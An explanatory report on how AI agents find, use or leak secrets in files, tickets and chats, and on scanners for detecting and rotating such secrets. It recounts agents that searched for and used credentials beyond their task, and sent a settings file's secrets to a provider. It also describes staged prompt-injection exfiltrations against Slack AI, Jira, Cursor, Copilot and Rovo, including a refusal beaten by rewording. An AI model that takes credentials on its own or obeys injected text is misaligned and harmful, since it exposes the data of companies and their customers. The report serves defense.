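An agent can do harm by reading a secret, even if it never uses it to log in. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* includes an example from NordLayer, a security company. A software tester asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's written instructions included fetching a GitLab token from a settings file, so the assistant had permission to use it. But the same file also held production passwords and access details for a personnel system and a business data service.

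The assistant read the whole settings file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to the outside company that ran the AI model. When it later encountered a fresh copy of the project without that file, it listed every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords. The assistant pointed out what it had done and recommended replacing the secrets.

NordLayer reports no case in which the assistant used any of the extra passwords. For three weeks it only came across them in a file that its instructions told it to open. When the file was missing, its behavior was closer to searching, since it collected far more than the one token it was looking for. The main result was new copies of the secrets in the assistant's session records and possibly with the AI provider. The assistant gave sound advice to replace the secrets, but only after it had been sending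 them out for three weeks.

NordLayer's other example is more about a person's decision than an agent's. An employee wanted an AI assistant to read pages in Confluence, the company's wiki, but the approved connector didn't allow it. The employee asked whether creating an API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. TechRadar describes this as an agent that bypassed company restrictions, but the employee proposed the token and gave the assistant access on purpose. The company's security team might still object, with good reason, because an administrator who checked only the connector would have believed the assistant couldn't read the wiki.

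### An agent that found eight of nine planted secrets

In a controlled test by GitGuardian, an agent found nearly every secret in a code repository but didn't use any. The company describes the test in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. Its researchers used ARTEX, a free program that lets AI agents carry out penetration tests, which are attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. The version they used had no secret scanner. They ran it on an imitation GitHub repository with nine planted credentials, some in settings files and others in older versions or side branches of the code.

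Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security. In every run where the agent investigated, it started searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials, and found eight of the nine secrets. One of the eight was an AWS key that the researchers had added and then removed in the next change.

This is good evidence for the third premise, that a reader with ordinary access can find the secrets. The agent needed only everyday developer commands. GitGuardian also counted about 45 such attack programs, including variants, and found that only four come with a secret scanner connected to the agent. The others rely on general abilities, such as running commands.

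The test is weaker evidence about whether an ordinary agent would go looking for credentials. A security assessment of a repository should include a check for exposed secrets, so the prompts were effectively instructions to search. An agent that answers questions about invoices has no such reason to search. GitGuardian doesn't give the number of runs, and its wording implies that in some of them the agent didn't investigate at all. If those were refusals, the model may have been more cautious than the headline result suggests.

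The model declined to use the secrets it had found, which is evidence against the idea that agents will use any working secret they can read. The evidence would be stronger if GitGuardian had named the model and explained whether the prompts gave it any reason to log in. In the GitHub case at Anthropic, Claude needed access to finish its work, but an agent that only has to write a security assessment can finish without logging in anywhere.

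### Agents that work for attackers

Real attackers have used the same program to find secrets and then log in with them. According to Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), attackers had agents in ARTEX search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which belong to programs with access to an organisation's Microsoft services. Microsoft reports that the agents then used the compromised programs for various other actions inside the victims' organisations.

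These attacks had been going on since August 2026, weeks after a developer published ARTEX on 26 July, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The agents tried the secrets they found, used the valid ones to get in, and took storage keys, keys for AI services and the contents of Azure Key Vault.

Azure Key Vault is Microsoft's secrets manager. The attackers' agents had no account there, but some of the leaked secrets belonged to programs that did. This chain is like the one from the closed ticket to the company's backups, except that here an exposed secret led into the secrets manager itself. An agent that a company keeps away from its secrets manager may therefore still be able to get in, if the text it reads contains the secret of a program that has access.

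In one case, an agent began taking data from a Key Vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this was a single case, not an average. Along the way, a batch of requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, and about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right one. GitGuardian writes that the agent did this without human help. According to Infobae, Microsoft is more cautious and treats such sequences as signs of an agent adapting to errors.

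The sources also disagree about which software was involved. GitGuardian treats the five-minute theft as part of the ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* points out that Microsoft attributes it to agentic software in general. Either way, an agent found a live secret in a large amount of text and used it to get in within minutes, which leaves an owner very little time to notice the leak and revoke the secret.

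Microsoft's *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) had already described agent-driven attacks that began with stolen service accounts, which the attackers used to explore victims' Azure systems, delete resources and get at more credentials. Later in the autumn, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, including attacks on credentials.

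People still directed at least some of this work. In a campaign studied by the security firm CrowdStrike, a human operator steered the agents at key decision points, according to Help Net Security. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of them after breaking in.

The ARTEX attacks support the third and fourth premises, because agents found live secrets and needed nothing else to get in. They are much weaker evidence for the fifth, because the attackers wanted their agents to use stolen secrets, while a company would fear its own support agent choosing to use them without being told to. The attacks do show that a company can't assume a model will be reluctant to use secrets. GitGuardian's test agent left the secrets alone, but attackers got agents in the same program to use them. The difference could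 come from the model or from the instructions, and without knowing either, a company can't tell which of these agents its own would resemble.

### What was in the way, and where the secrets were

In all four incidents where an agent looked for or used a secret without being told to, it had first met an obstacle. Claude had no GitHub login in one case and no search tool in another, the agent at PocketOS met a credential mismatch, and NordLayer's coding assistant couldn't find its settings file. Four incidents are too few to prove a pattern, and people are more likely to report an agent that does something odd than one that stops and asks for help. But the pattern makes sense, because an agent that already has the access it needs has little reason to use someone else's credentials.

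| Case | Where the secrets were | What the agent did | Who wanted the secret used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and the GitHub token | "An internal system" at Anthropic | Searched and used | Nobody |
| Claude and the Slack token | The computer it ran on | Found and used | Nobody, though Claude had broad permissions there |
| PocketOS | A file among the company's code | Searched and used | Nobody, by the founder's account |
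| NordLayer's coding assistant | A settings file and environment variables | Read and sent to an AI provider | The project team, but only one token |
| GitGuardian's test | An imitation repository | Searched, found eight of nine, declined to use them | Not stated |
| ARTEX attacks | Public GitHub | Searched and used | The attackers |

None of these cases clearly involves an agent taking a secret from a ticket, a wiki page or a chat. The secrets were in files, environment variables and code repositories. The GitHub token at Anthropic might be an exception, because Anthropic doesn't specify what kind of internal system it was on. In NordLayer's wiki example, the token gave access to the wiki but didn't come from it.

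Agents will probably do the same with credentials they find in tickets. A model can read a password in a ticket just as it can in a settings file. It may be even more likely to use one from a ticket, because a colleague's working command with the token still in it looks like the accepted way to solve the problem. The agent at PocketOS used a stray token from an unrelated file, even though nothing there suggested that this was the accepted approach.

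The main reason for doubt is that the agents that used secrets could run commands or send their own requests to other systems. The support agent in the original example can do neither. The cases are therefore more relevant to a coding agent with a Jira connector, which reads the bug report, searches old tickets for the cause and then runs commands to fix it. Companies have an obvious reason to set up agents like this, since the ticket describes the fault.

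A company could test whether it matters where an agent finds a credential. It would give a coding agent a task that fails at a login, and plant a harmless token that gets past the failure, in a project file for half of the runs and in an old ticket for the rest. It would record whether the agent read the token, whether it had been searching for credentials, and whether it used the token without asking. If the agent used both tokens about equally often, the evidence from files and repositories would also apply to tickets, at least for that agent. If it used only the token in the file, the fifth premise would be weaker for work artifacts than the PocketOS case suggests.

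## Tickets and messages that steer an agent towards secrets

The agents at Anthropic and PocketOS took credentials on their own initiative. An outsider can also steer an agent towards a secret by writing a ticket that the agent reads. If the agent then sends the secret out, the outsider can try to log in with it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written so that the agent takes it for an instruction. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that a language model receives the company's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a chatbot to say something embarrassing. A company that confuses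 the two may decide that prompt injection is the AI supplier's problem.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named a similar problem decades before language models. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so Tymshare had let it write to any file in the compiler's directory, which also held the billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

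The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and could not specify which authority it was using for each file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler wider permissions for the statistics.

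An agent can become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose the software company at first lets its support agent read only the ticket it is answering. Instructions hidden in that ticket can do little harm. If the company later lets the agent search the archive to improve its answers, the same instructions can steer it to every closed ticket.

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, references that identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The customer could then have given the compiler only files the customer was already allowed to write. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too. They suit an agent that needs a few known files, but a support agent has to use other customers' tickets to answer one customer's question.

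### Why tickets are a special case

A ticketing service is built to accept text from strangers, unlike a company's secrets manager, which customers can't write to. It also holds secrets, though it wasn't meant to. An outsider's instructions and a database password can therefore be in the same archive, and a single search, such as one for tickets about failed exports, may return both.

Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) describes an attacker who places the text in a Jira ticket by emailing a company's support address. Many companies automatically copy tickets from Zendesk, a customer support service, into Jira, according to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. A developer may think of Jira as an internal tool and not realise that some of its tickets contain text written by customers.

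Wikis and chats are usually less open, but contractors and guests may write in them, and employees upload documents they found online.

### The three conditions for theft

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It can read private material.
2. It reads text that an outsider may have written.
3. It has a way to send data out.

Snyk Labs uses the same three conditions. Supabase, which hosts databases, credits Willison in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) but restates his conditions as a language model, tools it can call by itself, and private data. This leaves out text from outsiders, so it would also cover an agent that reads only what an organisation's own staff have written.

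The support agent meets all three conditions with only two permissions. Reading tickets gives it access to private material and exposes it to text written by outsiders, and replying lets it send data out.

Suppose a customer files a ticket about a failed export. Further down is a paragraph that looks like a note from the support department and asks for the connection details from earlier export tickets. The agent searches the archive, finds a connection string that an engineer once pasted, and includes it in the reply. The customer can now log in to the database if it accepts outside connections.

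The company could stop this theft by removing any one of the conditions:

| Condition removed | What the company changes | What happens with the same ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Private material | The agent can search only published help articles | It may follow the note, but it finds no connection string |
| Outsiders' text | The agent answers questions from staff, using only pages that staff wrote | It never reads the note |
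| A way to send data out | The agent's answers go only to a support engineer, who writes the reply | The engineer sees the connection string and leaves it out |

Each change makes the agent less useful. Without the archive, it can't find solutions that exist only in old tickets. The other two changes require an employee to handle every ticket.

The second condition is also harder to remove than it looks, because the archive is full of customers' text. If the company stops the agent from reading new tickets but lets it search closed ones, a note that someone filed in January can still steer the agent when a search returns it in June.

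The third change works only if the engineer notices the password and the agent has no other way to send data. An agent that can open web addresses can put the password in an address on the outsider's server, which records the request. It can also put the password in the address of an image that software loads or a link that a person clicks. Willison writes that suppliers have promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that researchers reported, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This choice of fix is understandable, because a workplace assistant that can't read private material or other people's text is of little use.

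Removing one condition stops theft but may not prevent other damage. For example, if the agent can delete tickets, an outsider's note might still cause it to delete some.

### The Slack AI case of August 2024

In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed how someone could use Slack AI, which answers questions from a workspace's messages, to steal a key from a private channel. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace but no access to the private channel. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes the test:

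1. A user saved an API key in a private channel with no other members.
2. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted an instruction there.
3. The user asked Slack AI for the key. It retrieved both the user's message and the attacker's.
4. Following the attacker's instruction, Slack AI showed a false error message with a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key.
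5. If the user clicked the link, the key went to the attacker's server.

None of this broke Slack's rule that its AI features use only what the person asking can already access, since the user could read both messages. The rule controls what the assistant can read for someone, but not whose instructions it follows or where the answer goes.

The user had little chance of noticing the attack, because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results.

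PromptArmor told Slack about the problem on 14 August. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It pointed out that all members can search and view messages in public channels, and called this "intended behavior". But the key was in a private channel, and the public message mattered because the attacker had written it.

PromptArmor then published its findings. Slack announced a patch the next day, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

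The attack worked only if the attacker was already in the workspace and the victim asked a question that retrieved the attacker's message and then clicked a link. PromptArmor warned that outsiders might also get instructions to Slack AI through uploaded files, which it began reading on 14 August. PromptArmor had finished testing by then and didn't try this.

### Tickets, emails and documents in 2025 and 2026

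In later demonstrations, the attacker did not need an account inside the company. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes a test on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for handling customers' requests. An outsider filed a ticket with hidden instructions, and a support engineer processed it with an AI model connected to Jira through MCP. The model followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions and wrote internal data back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

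This resembles the invented ticket, since the outsider used one ticket both to steer the agent and to collect the data. But Waizel and colleagues mention only internal data, not a password or key. They work for Cato Networks, which sells controls for AI tools.

General Analysis, a security firm, showed a similar attack on a Supabase database. Willison (2025) recounts it in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor's coding agent to list the latest support tickets, and the agent reads customers' messages through an account that bypasses the database's rules about who may see which rows. According to Supabase, instructions planted in the messages made the agent fetch private data and write it into a field the attacker could see.

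Supabase had added warnings to query results telling the model not to follow commands in the data, and had tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to mislead. It had also tried using AI models to identify dangerous text. The company concedes that these measures reduced but didn't remove the risk, and now advises customers never to connect agents directly to live data.

Zenity Labs also tested Cursor, using a Jira ticket that could have come from a customer's email. The first ticket asked for API keys, and the agent refused, citing good security practice. When the tester reworded the request so that it no longer mentioned keys, the agent found a token in the code repository and sent it out. In a second test, the agent rejected several requests before a reworded one got it to find dummy AWS credentials in the developer's personal files. The tester had turned off automatic approval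 as a precaution, so the agent didn't send them.

These refusals show that training gives some protection, but it depends on the model recognising what is being requested. An engineer looking for a secret has no reason to disguise the request, but an outsider does, so tests with plain requests may overestimate how well an agent resists outsiders. In reply to Zenity Labs, Cursor said this was a known issue and recommended connecting only to tools that read trusted content, which would exclude a Jira project that accepts customers' emails.

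A single email was enough to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files, leak data without the victim clicking anything. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past Microsoft's prompt injection detector and its removal of links. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft has patched the flaw.

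Two findings from August 2026 concern Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, which can read Jira, Confluence and connected services such as Slack. In the first, a user uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo then adds text from tickets and wiki pages to a URL on the attacker's server and opens the URL, which sends the text to the attacker. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* also lists support tickets as a possible source of such instructions, although its published example uses an uploaded document.

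Turning off Rovo's web search didn't stop the attack, because Rovo could still open web addresses with a separate tool. An administrator could easily believe that the setting had stopped data from leaking. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian in May 2026 and wrote that Rovo was still vulnerable on 5 August. The Hacker News (2026) found no update to that report by 8 August, so it is unclear whether Atlassian has since fixed the flaw.

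In the second finding, the instructions were in a link that opened Rovo with a question already filled in. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) explains that one click by a logged-in user was enough to start the attack. In the test, Rovo sent out a private API key from Confluence, according to The Hacker News. Atlassian fixed this flaw on 8 July.

The Slack AI and RovoBlast tests show that an assistant can take a key from a chat or a wiki page and pass it towards an attacker. The cases of agents acting on their own lacked this evidence because the secrets in them were mostly in code and settings files. Neither test used a customer's ticket to steer the assistant, but the Jira test by Waizel and colleagues shows that a ticket can do this.

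### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers staged all of these thefts. The table lists what they took and what the disclosures contain about real attacks.

| Product | What carried the instructions | What the researchers took | Evidence of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Message in a public channel | API key from a private channel | None given |
| Jira Service Management, 2025 | Support ticket | Internal data | None given |
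| Supabase with Cursor, 2025 | Support ticket | Private data from a database | No reported customer leak, according to Supabase |
| Jira with Cursor, 2025 | Jira ticket | Token from a repository | None given |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Email | Data the assistant could read | None, according to Microsoft |
| Rovo, 2026 | Uploaded document | Tickets and wiki pages | None given |
| Rovo, 2026 | Link | API key from Confluence | None given |

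This is weak evidence that real attacks are rare. The researchers set out to show that an attack could work, and The Hacker News cautions that the lack of any mention of real attacks in the two Rovo reports doesn't mean nobody has used the techniques. Victims also might not notice an attack. A user who returned to the Rovo chat after PromptArmor's attack would see only the suggested ticket changes. Varonis adds that the assistant's actions appear under a legitimate user's name and look like ordinary work.

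### What a low success rate means

The researchers give only rough descriptions of how often their attacks worked. PromptArmor wrote that Slack AI had a "high likelihood" of following a malicious instruction, Varonis found that one click was "usually enough", and Zenity Labs needed several attempts. None of them gives a success rate for a current model. Newer models may resist these attacks better, although the Rovo findings show that at least one widely used product was still vulnerable in 2026.

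Even a low rate may not protect a company that accepts tickets from anyone. The table uses the same calculation as for the chance of meeting a live secret, this time for the chance that at least one ticket steers the agent. It assumes that the tickets are independent and that each has the chance shown on the left:

| Chance per ticket | 10 tickets | 100 tickets | 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
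| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls that figure a failing grade in web security. The 5% of malicious tickets that such a product misses still have to mislead the model. If the model follows one in ten of those, each ticket filed has a 0.5% chance of success, and an outsider who files 100 tickets has about a 39% chance that at least one works.

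The outcomes of real tickets aren't independent. A hundred copies of the same text will probably all fail for the same reason, so the table overstates the risk from a careless attacker. But a careful attacker changes the wording after each failure, and if the agent answers customers directly, its replies show what each version achieved. Once a version gets through, the attacker can reuse it, and the filter's average performance no longer matters much. The company's best chance is to notice the failed attempts and block the sender before one succeeds.

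However many tickets an outsider files, they can't steal a live secret from an archive that doesn't contain one.

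## Finding secrets in free text and revoking them

The software company can protect itself from outsiders and agents by finding the live secrets in its tickets and revoking them. Few teams seem to search for them systematically. In a survey in *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, 36 of 50 developers, testers and managers looked for secrets in issue reports by eye, the other 14 noticed one only when somebody pointed it out, and nobody used an automated tool. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, so other teams may do better.

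### How a scanner works

Most secret scanners start with known formats. A GitLab personal access token, for example, can consist of "glpat-" and 20 more characters. A regular expression, which is a compact description of a text pattern, matches any token of this kind:

```
glpat-[0-9A-Za-z_-]{20}
```

GitLab prioritizes tokens with a precise definition, usually a fixed prefix or suffix and a fixed length, because they cause few false alarms. GitHub (2024) searches issues, wikis, discussions and pull requests for more than 200 token formats. In 2024, it had found over 100,000 unique secrets outside code by August.

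Many secrets have no fixed format, so scanners also look for strings that seem random. They measure this with entropy, which is higher when a string uses many different characters about equally often:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character i. In "password", the letter "s" fills two of the eight places and six other letters fill one each, so the entropy is

(2/8 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.75 bits per character.

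The string "k7Qz2mXv9RtB4nLw" has 16 different characters, so its entropy is

16 × (1/16 × 4) = 4 bits per character.

A scanner that flags everything above 3.5 bits would catch the second string and ignore the first. It would also ignore every eight-character password, however random, because eight characters can't exceed 3 bits. It would usually flag harmless commit hashes, the long codes that identify changes in git. *AssetHarvester* (2024) attributes the secrets that scanners miss in code to poor entropy calculations and limited sets of rules.

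Nearby words also help identify secrets. A string after "password=" is more likely to be a secret than the same string after "build=". *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested scanners by putting generated keys into lines of code. In the first attempt, the lines used the variable name SECRET, and the scanner caught every key because a general rule matched that name. Changing the name to cfg_value revealed that some of the rules for specific keys were faulty.

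A scanner can then check whether the secret still works. GitHub's *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot* describes trying the credential on an unobtrusive address at the service that issued it. HashiCorp's scanner, Vault Radar, can test four kinds of secret: Google Cloud keys, AWS credentials, GitHub personal access tokens and JSON web tokens, a common format for login tokens. It also ranks a secret higher if it matches one stored in Vault, since most secrets in Vault belong to important systems.

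As a last step, some scanners use a language model to check from the surrounding text whether a string is a real secret. The model can recognise that the value in "apiKey=xxxxxxxxxx" is a placeholder, despite the suspicious name before it. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* recommends this approach for passwords, which conventional methods struggle to detect. But if another company runs the model, the scan sends that company the strings most likely to be secrets. An organisation can avoid this by running the model on its own servers.

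### Why tickets are harder than code

Patterns written for code make assumptions about the characters next to a secret, and these often fail in ordinary sentences. Mishra found such a fault in version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, a free scanner. For six of the nine key types it detected, Gitleaks recognised a key followed by a space or a quotation mark but missed one followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. It should therefore find an AWS key in the first of these lines and miss it in the second:

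```
Use <key> to restart the worker.
Use <key>, then restart the worker.
```

An ampersand often follows a token in a web address, and web addresses are common in logs. Mishra tested lines of code, not tickets, and wrote one of the three scanners compared, but Gitleaks's published rules confirm the cause. Mishra's scanner had a different fault and missed any key for the email service SendGrid that ended in a hyphen, which is one key in 64 if the last character is random.

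TruffleHog, the third scanner, worked with every character Mishra tried, but it detected only six of ten key types. It found AWS key identifiers only when the matching secret key was in the same file. In a chat, an engineer may post the identifier in one message and the secret key in the next, so a scanner that reads messages one at a time could miss both.

Logs contain many harmless strings that look random, such as build numbers and request identifiers. Screenshots need text recognition before they can be scanned. Tickets also mix commands with explanations, and a scanner may need both to recognise a secret. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages for AI agents, found that 76.3% of the leaks it identified could be detected only by reading the plain-language description together with the code.

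Plain passwords are the hardest. Suppose the engineer pastes this command for opening the customer database:

```
mysql -h db1.internal -u export_job -pmaple42 customers
```

A command might contain the password "maple42" directly after "-p". The password has no known prefix and is too short for high entropy, and the word "password" doesn't appear. A rule that flagged whatever follows "-p" would catch it, but would also flag port numbers and other values that aren't secrets, because "-p" has different meanings in different commands. A colleague might also write "same as the old one, but with 43 at the end". No pattern will match that, but a person or an agent could work out the password from it.

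GitHub's AI password detection did not cover issues or pull requests when it launched in 2024, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning detects generic passwords with AI (public beta)* (2024). GitGuardian's Jira scanner has a similar gap, so a company buying a scanner should ask which detectors work on tickets.

### A test on issue reports

*Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* tests how well different methods separate real secrets from lookalikes. Its data came from public GitHub issues containing words such as "key", "token" and "secret". After common harmless strings were filtered out, 761 patterns originally written for source code matched 54,148 candidate strings in 50,680 reports.

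They labelled every candidate by hand as a secret or not, judging from the surrounding text. Another author independently labelled 1,000 of them and agreed in 99.4% of cases. For ethical and legal reasons, nobody tried the strings on the services they belonged to, so a "secret" in this study is a string that looked real to a careful reader but may not have worked. The abstract gives 5,881 secrets, but the numbers in the training and test sets add up to 5,851. By either count, about 11% of the candidates were secrets.

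The researchers trained several models on three quarters of the data. Each model received a candidate with 200 characters of surrounding text. They then compared methods on 8,123 candidates that the models hadn't seen, including 888 secrets, using three measures:

- Precision is the share of flagged strings that are real secrets.
- Recall is the share of real secrets that the method flags.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are.

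| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 6.8% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Patterns and entropy | 11.2% | 97.5% | 20.1% |
| Patterns, entropy, keywords and other rules | 13.0% | 68.7% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o, with a few examples in the prompt | 70.5% | 92.9% | 80.1% |
| CodeBERT, a small model trained on the task | 92.5% | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-7B, a larger model trained on the task | 94.8% | 94.1% | 94.5% |

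Models that use context were far better at finding secrets than fixed rules, and CodeBERT did almost as well as the larger Qwen-7B. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one might do better without special training.

The 100% recall for patterns is weak evidence that they find every secret, because the patterns selected every candidate in the dataset and any secret they missed was left out. The researchers also read 500 randomly chosen reports and found no missed secrets. But if about 2% of those reports contained a secret, the check covered only around ten secrets, and patterns that miss one secret in ten would still pass it about a third of the time. The 6.8% precision is also odd, because flagging all 8,123 candidates would give a precision of 10.9%.

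Other tests of scanners have a similar problem with their answer keys. *SecretSifter* (2026) tests a scanner for web traffic against a list of secrets that language models and an analyst produced. If all of them overlooked a secret, missing it wouldn't lower any scanner's recall.

The researchers then tested their approach on 1,489 issue reports from 178 well-known projects. Only 30 contained a real secret. The model flagged 26 of those 30, along with 25 harmless reports. Its recall was 86.7%, but its precision fell to 51%. The abstract reports an F1 of 81.6% for this test, which averages the F1 for secrets with the F1 for harmless text, which is much easier to identify. For secrets alone, the F1 was 64.2%.

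### False alarms in 100,000 messages

A scanner's precision depends partly on how common secrets are in the text. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) used 12,000 secrets and 12,000 harmless strings. A scanner that flagged everything in that set would have 50% precision, but almost all of its alerts would be wrong in a company's chats.

To predict the number of alerts, a company needs the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless messages that the scanner flags. In the test on 178 projects, it was 25 out of 1,459, or 1.7%. If N messages include S with a secret, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate, then

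false alarms = f × (N − S), and misses = (1 − r) × S.

The table applies the rates from that test to 100,000 messages. The shares of messages with a secret are assumptions:

| Messages with a secret | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (2%) | 1,733 | 267 | 1,679 | 51% |
| 500 (0.5%) | 433 | 67 | 1,705 | 20% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 87 | 13 | 1,712 | 5% |

If the messages contain 100 secrets, the security team gets about 1,800 alerts, of which only one in 21 is real. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes 60 hours. A manager who relied on the published precision of 51% would have expected about 83 false alarms instead of 1,712. Another 13 secrets trigger no alert, so they are still in the messages after the review.

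The test included only 30 secrets, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The false alarm rate could also differ a lot in other text. A scanner should raise fewer false alarms in chats than in bug reports full of logs, because most chat messages contain nothing that looks like a key. The researchers caution that public GitHub issues may not represent private systems such as Jira. A company can measure its own rates by labelling a few thousand of its messages by hand.

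### Which alerts to handle first

A company can shorten the list by handling only the secrets that pass a check with the issuing service. GitGuardian warns that this approach will miss the 46% of critical secrets that have no such check. The figure covers open incidents at business customers on GitGuardian's US platform. GitGuardian has an interest in the result because it sells risk scoring as the alternative to ranking by validity.

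Still, the warning makes sense, because somebody has to build and maintain a separate check for each service, and GitGuardian has seen keys from more than 1,270 providers. A scanner should therefore report "could not check" separately from "no longer works".

GitGuardian's figures also show why teams ignore secrets they can't check. Of the 1.3 million such secrets, 17,000 are rated critical and another 80,000 high risk, so less urgent ones outnumber these two groups by about 12 to 1. The company estimates that about 10% of working secrets give access to little of value, such as a test environment.

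A small company can rank its alerts by what each secret gives access to, without a risk score. A connection string, for example, already names the server and the account. Secrets that give access to customer data, payments or the secrets manager should come first, whether or not a scanner could check them. Large backlogs are also manageable. GitHub reports that it worked through more than 20,000 alerts across 15,000 repositories.

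### What to do after finding a secret

Suppose the scan finds the customer database password in the four-year-old ticket. The company should first revoke the password, then replace it, remove the copies and check the logs for signs of use. If it cleans up the ticket first, the password keeps working in the meantime.

GitHub gives similar advice for code in its documentation. It advises owners to rotate an exposed credential immediately, and describes removing it from a project's history as slow and often unnecessary once the credential is revoked. Some services make revocation easy. If a scanner finds a GitHub personal access token, the person who receives the alert can report the token to GitHub, which revokes it and emails its owner.

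Revoking the password before creating a new one stops the export job for a while. If only a few employees can read the ticket, the company might reasonably set up the replacement first and accept another hour of exposure. If contractors or an agent that answers customers can read it, leaving the password active is riskier than a short outage. In both cases, an engineer should check afterwards that the old password no longer works, since some rotation schemes leave it active.

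The new password belongs in the secrets manager, where the export job can fetch it, not in a comment telling colleagues that the problem is solved. Vault Radar can open a ticket for each secret it finds. Such alerts need the same care, because any alert that quotes a secret in full creates another copy.

Once the old password no longer works, staff can safely type it into a search box to find the other copies. Removing them still has some value, because someone who reads "maple42" may guess that the new password is "maple43", and because the next scan will flag any remaining copies again.

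Finally, the company checks whether anyone used the password while it was exposed. The database's logs may show logins by export_job from an unfamiliar address or at a time when no export was running. If they do, the company also needs to look for accounts or keys that the intruder created, because these keep working after the original password stops. If the logs go back only 90 days, the company can't use them to rule out a theft two years ago.

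Redaction alone, such as replacing the password in a ticket with asterisks, doesn't help against anyone who has already read it or has another copy. About 18% of the open Docker registries that GitGuardian had scanned went offline within weeks, but in several cases their secrets still worked.

### Why companies put off rotation

Companies often don't revoke a leaked secret because they don't know what will break when it stops working. GitGuardian points out that the same credential may be in build systems, several code repositories and container images, and that teams and suppliers may share it. At the software company, the export_job account might also run a monthly finance report that nobody remembers until it fails. Revoking the password could cause an immediate outage that somebody will be blamed for, whereas leaving it active may never cause visible harm.

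GitGuardian's data from customers of another of its products suggests that delays in replacing secrets are common. Of the problems the product flagged, 60.4% were secrets still in use long after someone should have replaced them, and 15.6% were duplicates.

A company can make rotation less risky by finding out which programs use a secret before an emergency. If the database records the address of each login, the company should be able to identify most of the programs that use export_job, including the monthly report, from a month of logs. Giving each program its own account then limits what breaks when the company revokes one password.

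If a ticket contains another organisation's secret, the company has to warn the owner, who may not answer. Cloudflare had this problem with the other companies' keys in its stolen support cases. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations whose leaked private keys matched website certificates. Fewer than 10% replied. The certificates were revoked only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them, so it may be quicker to contact the issuer as well as the owner.

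### Stopping secrets before they reach the ticket

Warning people while they are still writing can prevent the copies. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chrome extension that gives such warnings for issues on GitHub and GitLab. When the user pastes text and stops typing, the extension sends the text to a server, which a company can run on its own machines. The server applies the same 761 patterns as in the earlier study and passes each match to the CodeBERT model. The extension then highlights likely secrets in red. This takes 198 milliseconds on average.

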